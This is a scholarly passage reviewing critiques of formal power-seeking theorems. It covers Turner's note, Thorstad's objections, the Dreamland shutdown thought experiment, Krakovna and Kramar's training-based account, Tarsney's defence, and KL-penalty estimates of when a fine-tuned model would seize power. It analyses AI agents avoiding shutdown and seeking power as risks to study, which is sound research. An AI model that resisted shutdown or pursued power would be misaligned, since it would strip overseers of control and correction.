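In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner objects that the paper's theorems treat the reward function as the agent's goal. In training, reward is a signal that changes the network's parameters, and the resulting model may pursue something else. For example, a model rewarded for correct proofs might learn to check each step carefully without caring about reward. One reply is that some training algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy, so it is still useful to know how optimal policies behave. This reply is strongest where training gets close to the optimum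 and weakest for behaviours that training seldom samples.

The note recommends the later paper with Tadepalli as more realistic. In that paper, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an agent, so training could be retargetable even if the agent does not pursue reward. Thorstad replies that this conjecture goes far beyond the proved results and needs its own argument. In language models, unequal reference probabilities also make retargeting harder.

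Thorstad also criticises the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the people who design an agent. An agent acts on its reward function, or on its uncertainty about that function, and the other reward functions in the orbit do not affect what it does. The count is informative only if designers could easily have ended up with one of those other functions, and Thorstad thinks this has to be argued for.

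The Dreamland thought experiment replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most agents would enter it rather than stay in the rest of the environment. A defender can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, but that means judging what agents value instead of counting states. The defender can also accept that most agents would enter, which would give designers an easy way to make an agent harmless. For an agent with a plain entropy bonus, this second reply may well be correct, since such an agent prefers a closed region with enough actions to an open one with fewer. Whether a fine-tuned language model would enter depends on its rewards and on how likely the reference policy is to enter.

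Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to account for training in the theory. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* interprets them as treating every reward function consistent with good behaviour in training as equally likely to be learned. Thorstad objects that trained systems generalise from the features of situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one.

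Unequal probabilities can reverse the conclusion. Suppose each reward function that favours shutdown has 99 permuted versions that favour staying on. If all 100 are equally likely, the agent shuts down 1% of the time. If the one that favours shutdown is 1,000 times as likely as each of the others, the agent shuts down 91% of the time. The count still indicates how strongly training must influence the probabilities to reverse the conclusion. Thorstad accepts that ordinary training may offer too little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks.

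Christian Tarsney defends a narrower claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He considers agents that maximise expected utility and whose goals are unknown, with every permutation of a utility function equally likely. In his strongest sense, an option gives more power if it lets the agent improve on everything the alternative offers, whatever the agent's preferences. Almost all of these agents choose that option. If they instead chose by softmax over optimal values, they would still favour it at every temperature, but only slightly at high temperatures.

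Most real options involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict these agents' choices. With ten outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. If one outcome is worth 0 and the others 1, the first option is worth 1 and the second 0.92. If one outcome is worth 1 and the others 0, the first option is worth 0.11 and the second 0.25. Which option gives more useful power therefore depends on whether the agent wants to avoid one bad outcome or reach one good one.

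Tarsney expects the theory to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Nearly every goal then favours seeking that power, unless the risks are high or the alternative is already very good. In response to the demand for precise probabilities, he says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be cause for worry. But he concedes he has not shown that the goals of real AI systems resemble random ones.

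His agents also have no reference policy. Under a KL penalty of β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 for seizing power can outweigh reference odds of up to 22,000 to 1 against it. If those odds were a million to 1, the trained model would seize power only about 2% of the time.
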